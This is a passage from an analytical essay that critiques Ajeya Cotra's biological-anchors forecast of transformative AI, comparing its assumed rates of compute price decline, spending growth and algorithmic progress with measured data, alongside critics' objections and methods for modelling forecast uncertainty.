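The blogger Nostalgebraist objected, in Astral Codex Ten's summary, that Cotra's model depends mainly on a different input, the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will be able to afford even an extremely expensive method, such as re-running evolution.

Results from the full model partly support this. They show the chance that a transformative model is affordable by 2100 for different total improvements in computation per dollar.

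| Improvement over 2020 | Affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 864-fold | 52% |
| 86,400-fold | 66% |
| 8.6-million-fold (roughly Cotra's forecast) | 78% |

Each tenfold drop in the price of computation adds 6 or 7 percentage points to the model's probability of transformative AI, as one would expect from a distribution spread over some twenty orders of magnitude. If prices didn't fall, that probability would not reach 50% this century, so Cotra's median depends on falling prices.

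The 34% that remains is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model only restates Moore's law. On Cotra's assumptions, 1% of US GDP in 2100 would be about $2.2 trillion, which would buy 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 prices. After two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, that is enough to meet the short-horizon anchor's median requirement but less than a hundredth of the medium-horizon anchor's.

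Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth first, and that the model is still useful for turning them into a date. The meteor comparison understates how much the price assumption matters, because a meteor either hits or doesn't, while prices can fall at many different speeds, and the speed changes the date.

Nostalgebraist's description fits Cotra's probabilities for 2080 or 2100 well, but not those for 2040. In the worked example, the gap closes by 0.39 OOM a year. Falling prices account for 0.12 OOM of that, or 31%, and spending accounts for 38%. If prices had stopped falling in 2025, the date would slip by about seven years. Later in the century, Cotra's spending grows only as fast as the economy, at 0.013 OOM a year, and algorithms are near their ceilings. If prices still halve every 2.5 years then, falling prices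 account for about 90% of the progress.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes much the same complaint about the far end of the model. Karnofsky had argued that computation would probably become plentiful enough this century to meet even very conservative requirements, such as those of the long-horizon and evolution anchors. The comment attributes this conclusion mainly to an optimistic price forecast, and gives an 80% chance that the hardware milestones in Cotra's report are too optimistic. By Cotra's figures, the largest affordable run in 2100 is about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, only twice the median of the evolution anchor after its full five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, so a modest shortfall in hardware would put that median out of reach. Slower hardware progress matters little for earlier dates. If the price of computation halves every 3.5 years, the recent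 trend that the comment cites, the worked example is delayed by 1.6 years.

Nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress deserved as little trust as her hardware forecast, and Astral Codex Ten treats this as the more important criticism. The table at the start of this section supports that view, since threefold yearly progress brings the date forward by 7.8 years, but only because the formula has no ceiling. If algorithms can save at most three orders of magnitude, as Cotra assumed for the medium-horizon anchor, they reach that ceiling in a little over six years and the gain shrinks to 3.8 years. With the short-horizon anchor's ceiling of two, the gain almost disappears, because the example already uses two orders of magnitude by 2041. A forecaster who corrects Cotra's algorithmic rate but keeps her ceilings will therefore move the date much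 less than the new rate suggests.

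## How the assumed rates compare with what happened

Enough data now exist to check the rates in these models, but it is too early to check the dates. Cotra's inputs gave only an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, so the absence of one in December 2026 is little evidence for or against her forecast. For now, her date can only be compared with current forecasts, which vary widely.

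On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He uses the term to mean, roughly, AI that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can. Two days later, in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. Erdil's median for full automation is still about ten years earlier than Cotra's original median for when a transformative model would become affordable.

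### Assumed and measured growth

In early 2025, John Croxton compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with measurements from Epoch AI. He estimated that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, whereas the model assumed about 2.5-fold. Scott Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's model in a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, also using Epoch AI's measurements. His figures are 10.7-fold a year measured and 3.6-fold assumed.

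The table splits Cotra's assumptions at 2025, when her spending forecast changes pace.

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 4 | 1.4 | 2.5 (Croxton), 3.5 (Epoch AI, 2026) |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35–1.6 |
| Length of the run | not modelled | not modelled | 1.4–1.5 |
| Training compute | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 (Alexander), 4–5 (Croxton) |
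| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 7 | 2.4 | 10.7 (Alexander), 12 (Croxton) |

Multiplying the first three measured rows doesn't give exactly the fourth, partly because longer runs cost more, so Epoch AI's spending figure already includes some of the growth in run length.

The two measured totals differ because they use different figures for growth in physical compute. Epoch AI's growth rates for the number of chips (1.7), the length of runs (1.5) and the speed of each chip (1.4) multiply to 3.57, and a threefold algorithmic gain raises that to 10.7. Alexander probably used this product. Croxton used the directly measured growth in training compute, which is 4 to 5 times a year, and multiplying the low end by the same threefold gain gives 12. Spending has grown faster than the number of chips because newer chips cost more, so if Alexander used the growth in chip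 numbers as his measure of spending, that would help explain why he found Cotra and Davidson "pretty close" on spending.

The assumed totals are further apart. Croxton's 2.5 comes from the settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which the share of world output spent on computing grows by 19% a year, the share of computing that goes to training by 55% and the world economy by 3%. Software research grows by 18% a year, which at returns of 1.25 makes algorithms 1.23 times as efficient each year. Together these multiply to 2.3, and population growth and slow hardware gains account for most of the rest. Alexander's 3.6 is harder to trace because it matches neither of Cotra's two periods. It may be an average over both, or a mistake, since his figure for measured growth in physical compute is also 3.6. Effective compute grew much faster than the models assumed, with an annual growth factor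 three times the assumed one by Alexander's figures and nearly five times by Croxton's.

### Cotra's figures for 2025

Cotra predicted the scale of training by 2025 more accurately than the growth rates after it. She expected a $1 billion run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at a time when the largest runs cost a few million dollars. GPT-4.5 cost roughly $400 million, and the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026. Alexander told a reader that she had got the size of 2025's top model almost exactly right.

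Cotra's original price forecast for 2025, 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, was also close. An H100 that achieves a third of its peak speed and rents for $2.12 an hour, the central estimate for GPT-4.5, delivers 5.6 × 10¹⁷. In 2022 she corrected her forecast to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, nearly seven times the H100 figure. A developer that owns its chips, or uses them more efficiently, would get more FLOP per dollar than the renter, but the correction probably still made her 2025 forecast less accurate. At the corrected price, her $1 billion run would have been 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is probably too high.

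Cotra assumed that growth would slow after 2025. It is early to judge that assumption, but so far there is no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and that Anthropic's, which was only $433 million in 2023, is quadrupling. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The largest training run may be growing more slowly than whole companies and data centres, but Cotra assumed that by now spending on it would be growing only 1.4-fold a year, and training compute 1.9-fold.

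### Croxton's update of Davidson's model

Croxton made two changes to Davidson's model and reported what each did to the date of full automation.

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

He kept Davidson's returns to research at 1.25 and set research inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year, so that algorithms would improve threefold a year. For hardware spending, he raised only the growth in the share of computing that goes to training. He did not change worldwide spending on chips before the "wake-up", because in early 2025 the AI boom had not yet meaningfully increased chip production.

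The second change lowers the compute required for full automation. Davidson originally assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP and the first 1% of tasks 10³⁰, six orders of magnitude less. Croxton estimated that the best models of late 2024 had about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms, and judged that they could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. If the gap between the first tasks and the last is as wide as Davidson thought, full automation needs only about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

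This is a real test of the requirement, which forecasters seldom get, but both of its inputs are uncertain. Croxton inferred the size of OpenAI's o1 partly from the price of using it. His 2.5% is a judgement within a range of 1% to 10%, informed by METR tests in which models scored roughly as well as human researchers who had about four hours. He called the new growth rates uncontroversial and the new requirement debatable.

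He then built three scenarios, and in two of them growth slows as costs rise. AI can do all tasks by the end of 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and around 2035 in the conservative one. His overall mean was 2030. The aggressive scenario is almost certain to be wrong, since only a few weeks of 2026 remain.

Alexander writes in a review that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but omits that Croxton also lowered the requirement, which Epoch AI did not measure. The measured growth rates alone give late 2034. The lower requirement alone brings the date forward by eight years, more than the growth rates do.

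### Why Cotra moved her median to 2040

In 2022, before most of these data existed, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her most important reason was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. If the field would otherwise need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made its research ten times faster would shorten the wait to one year.

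The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had assumed that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which would require training on long horizons. An AI that writes code for AI research might never need that ability, because it could learn from the large supply of existing code and work on tasks similar to those in its training. She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second.

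Smaller updates pointed the same way: the price correction, steady progress in deep learning, surprisingly fast gains on some benchmarks, and the likelihood that AI's commercial success would draw more money into research. Chinchilla pushed in the other direction, because Cotra fixes the size of the model first and the new scaling law calls for more data at that size. One reader objected that a better training method can't make the task harder, since developers could keep using the old one. That is right if the target is a level of performance. Cotra's conclusion does follow for a brain-sized model trained with the best ratio of data to parameters, though it is strange that a discovery that made training cheaper would raise the estimated training requirement.

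Readers also noticed that Cotra's probability rose by nearly four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year in the 2040s. She answered that budgets were growing too fast for the growth to last, so the chance of success would climb quickly during the boom and slowly afterwards, though she was not sure exactly how this would work out. One reader replied that her numbers make sense only if the boom is fairly certain to end around 2040, and that allowing for uncertainty about the date would smooth the curve.

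### Was one bad parameter to blame?

Alexander thinks Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%, and he thinks correcting this one number would have brought her date very close to what people expect now.

With the assumed rates, the run in the worked example becomes affordable in 2041. The table shows how many years after 2025 it becomes affordable if measured rates replace one or both of the assumed ones. In the last column, algorithmic progress can reduce the compute needed by at most three orders of magnitude, as Cotra assumed for her medium-horizon anchor.

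| Measured rate used | Years, no ceiling | Years, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Algorithms, 3 times a year | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| Training compute, 3.6 times a year | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Without a ceiling, Alexander is roughly right, although faster growth in physical compute brings the date forward almost as much as faster algorithmic progress does. With Cotra's ceiling, physical compute matters more. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone gives about 2038, while correcting both rates gives 2031. So at least two inputs were badly off for the years after 2025, and the ceiling is a third.

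The 2031 date depends on the spending boom continuing. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, spending has to grow 2.4-fold a year to keep training compute growing at its measured rate. The 2031 training run would then cost roughly $235 billion, a little under Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP.

The measured rate for algorithms is also less certain than the review implies. Epoch AI's 80% range runs from 2 to 50 times a year, and Whitfill's correction would put progress far below 3. The threefold rate also describes language models, whereas Cotra was guessing how fast the compute requirement for a transformative model falls. She had lengthened her halving times because she doubted that gains on narrow tasks would fully carry over. Her caution now looks excessive, because language models have turned out to be much less narrow than the image classifiers she had data on, but the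 threefold rate is still not a measurement of what she was estimating.

Faster algorithmic progress is also, in one respect, a reason to forecast a later date. After six years of threefold annual gains, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020, more than the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold annual gains, it is equivalent to 10³² FLOP, which also exceeds the short-horizon median. Anyone who adopts the faster rate should therefore put less weight on the lowest compute requirements, since developers have had that much effective compute and no transformative model has appeared. The adjustment should be modest for now, because Cotra's definition allows researchers two to five years to learn how to use the compute.

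### Whether the answer came first

The AI researcher Richard Ngo offered a less flattering explanation, that social pressure may have largely determined Cotra's forecast in advance. In his view, if she had started with the correct rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted another assumption until the date looked reasonable again. He did not accuse her of deceit, only of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time.

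Alexander replied that he had taken this idea seriously but believed it less after looking into it. Hernandez and Brown had written nearly the only usable study of algorithmic progress, so Cotra had little room to choose a different number, and her other inputs were more or less correct. He thought her date would have been much too late even if she had adjusted the study's rate towards faster progress. The worked example partly supports him. With Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted 16-month halving time, the date moves only from 2041 to 2038. The other four or five years of the error from the algorithmic-progress assumption come from the study's own low rate.

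Ngo pointed in turn to her 2022 revision, which lists several changes that shorten the forecast. None of them simply corrects the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020 without any new data. This shows how much freedom the model left her, but not that she used it to reach a respectable answer. Ngo conceded that his hypothesis is worryingly hard to disprove.

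### A starting point without a date

David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* shared it with readers and asked whether everyone had missed it. Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons of artificial and natural systems, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

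Alexander first responded that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, which should avoid some of the difficulty. Cotra's defence was that her distribution left room for ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction. That defence works at her assumed rate, where ten years of progress amounts to 1.2 orders of magnitude, but not at threefold a year, where it amounts to 4.8.

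This weakens the claim that a single correction fixes the model. If the starting point isn't tied to a particular year, it may be several orders of magnitude too high or too low, and that error could have offset the error in the rate or added to it. Replacing 1.3 with 3 gives a date closer to current opinion, but that isn't evidence that the starting point was right.

### Reasoning models and the requirement

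A rebuttal on the forum LessWrong rejects Alexander's account of why AI progress sped up and credits reasoning models instead. It argues that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, progress came from something Cotra's model did not include. Alexander had considered reasoning models but thought their effect was too small to show up on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

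Alexander's argument is stronger for the first reasoning models. Their gain was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, or about a year of growth at the measured pace. A reader of the rebuttal added that extra computation at run time soon costs more than hiring people, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs. The rebuttal is more convincing in its claim that the hard part was estimating the compute requirement and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Croxton's results are consistent with this, since his revised requirement moved the date more than his revised rates did.

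Alexander also thinks that the horizons were off, but he confuses two kinds of length. He argues that METR's tests rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor because AI can already do most software tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. METR measures the tasks that a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training. Developers have trained language models mostly on predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, and those models now complete tasks that take people hours. This suggests that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer work, which makes the anchors that require less compute more plausible. The evidence is inconclusive because developers have also used reinforcement learning on longer tasks, and nobody has published how much of the improvement came from it.

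## Entering the rates as probability distributions

A forecaster in 2020 could not have known that algorithms would improve threefold a year, but could have allowed for the possibility. Cotra's model uses a probability distribution for the compute requirement, but fixed halving times for the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn argues that these fixed rates make the model overconfident. He would have preferred a distribution for each rate that changes over time, but the model had no place for them, so he widened his personal forecast by judgement. The gap between its 10% and 75% dates is 30 years (2028 to 2058), modestly wider than the 27 years (2025 to 2052) in his best-guess version of the model.

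### What uncertain rates do to the date

In the worked example, a gap of 6.4 OOM closes at 0.39 OOM a year. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to three cases for algorithms: they stop improving, they improve at the example's rate, or they improve threefold a year. The gap then closes at 0.27, 0.39 or 0.75 OOM a year, which takes 23.7, 16.4 or 8.5 years and gives a date of 2048, 2041 or 2033.

The average of these waits is 16.2 years. A forecaster who first averaged the rates would get 0.47 OOM a year and a wait of 13.6 years. The two answers differ because the wait is the gap divided by the rate, so a slowdown lengthens it by more than an equal speed-up shortens it. Lowering the rate from 0.47 to 0.27 adds ten years to the wait, while raising it to 0.67 removes four.

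The requirement is uncertain too. If the gap follows a normal distribution with a mean of 6.4 OOM and a standard deviation of 3, and the rate is fixed at 0.39, there is a 7% chance that the run is affordable by 2030, close to the 8% in Cotra's model. The table compares this fixed-rate forecast with one that uses all three rates.

| Affordable by | One fixed rate | Three equally likely rates |
|---|---|---|
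| 2030 | 7% | 10% |
| 2040 | 43% | 53% |
| 2050 | 87% | 80% |
| 2060 | 99% | 95% |

Early and late dates both become more likely. The chance that the run is still out of reach in 2060 rises from under 1% to 5%, and the median moves from 2041 to 2039.

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett made the same complaint as Hobbhahn. He expected the corrected forecast to be later as well as wider, because he also thought hardware would improve more slowly. A reader replied that the extra uncertainty should make Barnett take 2030 more seriously, since it makes early dates more likely too. The table supports the reader's point, although a distribution weighted towards slow rates could still make early dates less likely.

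### How wrong trends usually are

Three equally likely rates are easy to work with, but their probabilities aren't based on measurements. For the price of computation, the size of past errors in similar forecasts is a better basis for them.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

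y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecast extends the past average. Shocks in this model are permanent, so a cost that jumps one year is expected to stay higher, whereas fitting a straight line implies that the cost will return to the line. That is a poor description of a passing shortage like the one behind the GPU rents of 2026, but it stops the forecaster from assuming that every surprise will reverse itself.

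A forecast τ years ahead, made from m past yearly changes, then has an error variance of

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year, and the second comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the drift by the horizon τ, so the second term grows with τ².

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts as if from past dates and compared them with what happened. Their 53 technologies included transistors, memory chips, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

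Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that good and bad years tend to cluster. If a share θ of each year's shock carries over into the next, the variance over long horizons rises by a factor of about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). They chose a θ of 0.63 to fit the errors, which makes this factor 1.9. Matching the errors' overall size is therefore weak evidence for clustering, though the same value did fit at all 20 horizons. When they estimated θ from each technology's own record, the average was only about 0.25, so clustering may not fully explain the errors.

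The test probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, for two reasons. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not reliably fallen, including nuclear power, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Also, few of the records were long enough to check forecasts more than 11 years ahead, and at those horizons there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast.

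### Twenty years of cheaper computation

To apply the method to the price of computation, take Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years, which is a fall of 0.277 a year in natural logarithms. The GPU record that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used, from 2006 to 2021, supplies 15 yearly changes. For K, Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies are also more erratic, with

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement,

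which gives 0.23 here. The standard deviation of a 20-year forecast is therefore

0.23 × √(1.9 × (20 + 20²/15)) ≈ 2.17

in natural logarithms, or 0.94 OOM.

The central forecast is that a dollar buys 256 times as much computation after 20 years. The improvement has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling between 30-fold and 2,200-fold, and a 95% chance of falling between about 4-fold and 18,000-fold. The narrower range corresponds to average halving times of 4.1 and 1.8 years. The superforecasters' median of 4.1 years, which looked very pessimistic beside Cotra's figure, is at the slow end of that range, so progress at that rate would not be a surprising departure from the central forecast.

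More than half of the variance comes from the short record. A 74-year record, like the one AI Impacts describes, would reduce the standard deviation to 0.70 OOM. That calculation assumes the same underlying rate throughout, but the doubling time was 1.6 years in the long record and 2.5 years in the GPU record. The choice of K matters more than the length of the record. Using the K of 0.38 for DRAM in Farmer and Lafond's data would raise the standard deviation to about 1.6 OOM.

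This uncertainty in the price has little effect on the date in the worked example. Over 16.4 years its standard deviation is 0.8 OOM, which moves the date by about two years either way. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so combining 0.8 OOM with a requirement that is already uncertain by 3 OOM raises the total only to √(3² + 0.8²), or 3.1 OOM. Entering the price as a distribution therefore changes the forecast little before mid-century.

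Over 75 years, however, the same formula gives a standard deviation of 2.9 OOM, as large as the uncertainty about the requirement, and combining the two gives 4.2 OOM. This calculation applies the formula far beyond the 20 years that Farmer and Lafond tested, and it ignores Cotra's ceiling on price improvements. It still suggests that using fixed prices makes the model's figures for 2100 look much more certain than they are.

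Hobbhahn's criticism matters most for algorithmic progress. Unless algorithms reach a ceiling first, the difference between no progress and threefold yearly progress over the example's 16.4 years is 7.8 orders of magnitude, which is larger than the gap itself.

### Prices that follow production

Farmer and Lafond's method uses only the calendar. An older rule, Wright's law, ties cost to experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant fraction each time the total number ever built doubled. In symbols,

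log(cost) = constant + ω × log(cumulative production),

where ω is negative. For transistors, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate an ω of −0.85, so each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 44%.

They compared Wright's law with a simple time trend on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual later production figures, which no real forecaster has. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) had also ranked Wright's law first, with the time trend close behind.

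The near-tie has a mathematical explanation, which Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If production grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative production does too, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling becomes a fixed percentage fall per year. The logarithm of cumulative transistor production grew by 0.58 a year. Multiplying this by ω gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.49, and the measured fall was 0.50.

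The rules give different forecasts once production departs from its trend. If cumulative transistor production had grown half as fast, under Wright's law the cost would have halved every 2.8 years instead of every 1.4, while the time trend would not change. Applied to AI chips, Wright's law implies that a building boom would make computation cheaper sooner, and that prices would fall more slowly once the boom ended.

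That inference holds only if production causes the savings. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation is well established but the causation is not. Cheaper products also sell more, which would produce the same correlation with the causation reversed. They also cite work that found steady cost reductions in fields where experience did not grow exponentially. A forecaster could reasonably treat the strength of the causal link as uncertain, ranging from no effect to the full effect of Wright's law.

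### Rates that change over time

Drawing one random growth rate for the whole century leaves out the possibility of a fast period followed by a slow one. Suppose effective compute in the worked example grows at the measured 10.7-fold a year until the spending boom ends, and at 0.39 OOM a year afterwards. If the boom lasts three years from 2025, the run becomes affordable after 11.5 years, in 2036. If it lasts five years, the date is 2033, and if it lasts seven, growth during the boom alone makes the run affordable by 2031. In this example, the length of the boom matters more than the exact growth rate during or after it.

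One way to forecast such slowdowns is to fit an S-curve, in which growth starts exponential and levels off as it nears a limit. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) reports a tested method for forecasting new technologies this way. Its 90% range for the world's solar electricity in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 16, even though solar power has a long and unusually regular record. Spending on AI training has a much shorter record, so its range for 2050 should probably be wider.

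Hardware trends may also depend on growth in factory spending that can't last. A reader of Barnett's comment who works in the chip industry raised Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years. One factory of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cost $17 billion in 2020, when the world economy produced about $85 trillion. If the economy doubles every 25 years, one factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080, so the trend has to end well before then. The reader calculated that if factory spending grew only as fast as the economy, the halving time of a price trend that depended on it could lengthen about sixfold, from 3.5 years to around 20.

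Another reader replied that factories' output had risen along with their cost, so the cost per chip had stayed fairly steady. The first reader answered that manufacturers can't build a fiftieth of a factory, and that smaller, cheaper factories would produce much less per dollar. This dispute is a good reason to let the price trend weaken in later decades instead of drawing one halving time and keeping it until 2100, though it doesn't settle when the slowdown will come.

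### Inputs that move together

Drawing each rate separately treats the rates as unrelated, which can badly misstate the range of dates. In the worked example, each of the three rates has a standard deviation of 0.05 OOM a year. The table shows the wait when the combined rate is one standard deviation above or below its average.

| How the rates are related | Shorter wait (years) | Longer wait (years) |
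|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 13 | 21 |
| All three rise and fall together | 12 | 27 |
| Prices and spending cancel out, algorithms are independent | 15 | 19 |

In the short run, heavy demand raises chip prices, as it does in *GATE*, and this partly offsets the higher spending. Over longer periods the relationship may reverse, because the same spending pays for new factories and, if Wright's law is causal, for experience that lowers costs. A forecaster therefore needs different correlations between spending and chip prices for 2028 and 2045.

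Computation and algorithms probably move in the same direction, as they do in the forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Barnett expected something similar, because a hardware slowdown would put more pressure on researchers to find better algorithms but would also leave them less new computing power for testing them. If he is right, slow hardware progress would come with slow algorithmic progress, and fast with fast, so both the early and late tails would be thicker than if the two rates were drawn independently.

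Nobody has measured these correlations well. Forecasters should at least run the model with several plausible values for them and report how much the tails change.

### Sampling the inputs, then overruling the result

Monte Carlo simulation is the usual tool for combining many uncertain inputs, and both Davidson and the AI Futures Project use it. The model's probability that transformative AI arrives before 2035 is the share of simulated arrival dates that fall before that year.

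The group's own account, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, describes some of the parameter values as supported by data and the rest as intuitive guesses. The forecasters also adjust the model's output. With group member Eli Lifland's parameters, the simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2062. His final forecast moved these dates to mid-2032 and 2085.

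His main reason was that the model probably contains mistakes nobody has found yet. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model, moving its median for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030. He later thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. He also suspected that a shortage of training data, which the model does not represent separately, could slow progress somewhat.

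The change to the median is small, at a year and a half, but the 23-year change to the 90% date shows that Lifland thought the sampled inputs captured much too little of the late tail. A simulation can only account for the sources of error that its builders modeled.

Some of his adjustments delayed the forecast, but he also raised the chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo, by contrast, mostly deferred to the model, even though he intuitively expected the automated coder in less than five years.

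### When the distributions are guesses too

A distribution can be as wrong as a single number, as past estimates of algorithmic progress show. The sources Cotra consulted in 2020 suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, which she adjusted to between 24 and 42. A distribution from 13 to 42 months would still have excluded the 7.6 months that threefold yearly progress implies. Following Hobbhahn's advice with the evidence of the time would have helped a little, but it would have prevented the largest known error in the model's rates only if the forecaster had deliberately gone beyond the range the sources suggested.

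Forecasters tend to give ranges that are too narrow or centered on the wrong value. Farmer and Lafond mention that for decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Their own method avoids this problem because they set the width of its ranges from past errors, which they could do only because they had thousands of forecasts with known outcomes.

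Models of transformative AI have nothing comparable. A review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists the absence of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It calls for open sensitivity analyses and for people outside the forecasting groups to test the influential models against events as they happen. Until someone does this, a 90% range from a simulation reflects only its builders' beliefs.

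The objection is weaker against the price of computation than against the other inputs, because there are decades of price data and a tested formula for forecast error. There is less evidence on algorithmic progress, and there are almost no measurements for Cotra's horizon length. If a forecast reported how much each input contributed to the width of its distribution, readers could see which part rests on data.

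### Does the model narrow anyone's uncertainty?

Barnett argued more broadly that Cotra's report should hardly change what a reasonable person already believed. Before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and nothing in the report changed his view much. But he thought it usefully rebutted people who put AI centuries in the future, and praised it as a base for other people's models.

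The model's results support his view. With Cotra's inputs, it gives a 10% chance that the training run is affordable by 2031 and a 22% chance that it is still unaffordable in 2100. The model's range was therefore almost as wide as his range of 10 to 100 years even before anyone entered the rates as probability distributions. If his range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, its midpoint is 32 years after 2020, or 2052, which is also the model's median.

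The model lets a forecaster learn from later evidence. If training compute grows fourfold in a year, or its growth slows, that has a definite effect on the model's forecast date, whereas someone who simply believes transformative AI is 10 to 100 years away has no obvious reason to revise that range. This helps only if the model's structure is roughly right, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it isn't.

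### Wider inputs to the wrong model

Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, criticised the report in 2021 through an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy. He mainly argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in completely different ways, so the amount of computation evolution used is almost no guide to how much researchers will need. That amount depends on the method, and anyone who knew the right method would be close to building the system. On this view, treating the rates as uncertain does not help, because the forecaster is putting careful error bars on a quantity with no known connection to the answer. He thought the report's many alternative calculations could do harm by lending it authority, when so much uncertainty should have led its author to start again.

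He also checked the model against the past. Its slow algorithmic progress seemed to imply that developers could have matched GPT-2 using pre-transformer methods and only about twice the computation, or reached professional level at Go using the methods of 2006 and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computation. He found both implications absurd. Later evidence supports him on GPT-2. Even in small experiments, Gundlach's team found that the older LSTM design needed 8 to 29 times as much compute as a transformer. A wide distribution for algorithmic progress could include multiples of that size, but it could not capture his stronger suspicion that some new methods do things older ones would not have done at any affordable scale.

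Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI for a prediction. The report estimates when a very wasteful method of building it would become affordable, but doesn't assume that developers will get there by enlarging the networks of 2020. He argued that researchers with enough computation for that method, and decades to look for a better one, would probably succeed by then. In his view, the differences between evolution and engineering don't invalidate the argument, because it needs only the guess that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He conceded that the comparisons involve a lot of guesswork.

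Karnofsky's reply counters the claim that the biological figures are irrelevant. Someone who thought AI might be a thousand years off should change their mind on learning that researchers will soon be able to afford as much computation as evolution used. The reply gives less support to the model's median of 2052, because a valid upper bound can still be decades later than the actual date. Yudkowsky also thought the model's dates were too late, but he presented this as a separate judgement, and Karnofsky noted that Yudkowsky did not seem to argue for a different path by which AI would arrive sooner. On its own, Yudkowsky's objection to the method supports widening the forecast but not moving it earlier.

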